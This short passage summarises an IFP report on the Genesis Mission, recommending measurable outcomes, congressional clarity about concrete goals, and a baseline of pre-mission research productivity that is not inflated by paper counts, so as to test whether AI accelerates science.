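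IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* recommends that the department offer measurable outcomes and that Congress require clarity about the mission's concrete goals. Both would help test whether AI speeds up science. The department would also need to record how productive research was before the mission began, using a measure that doesn't rise just because more papers are published.
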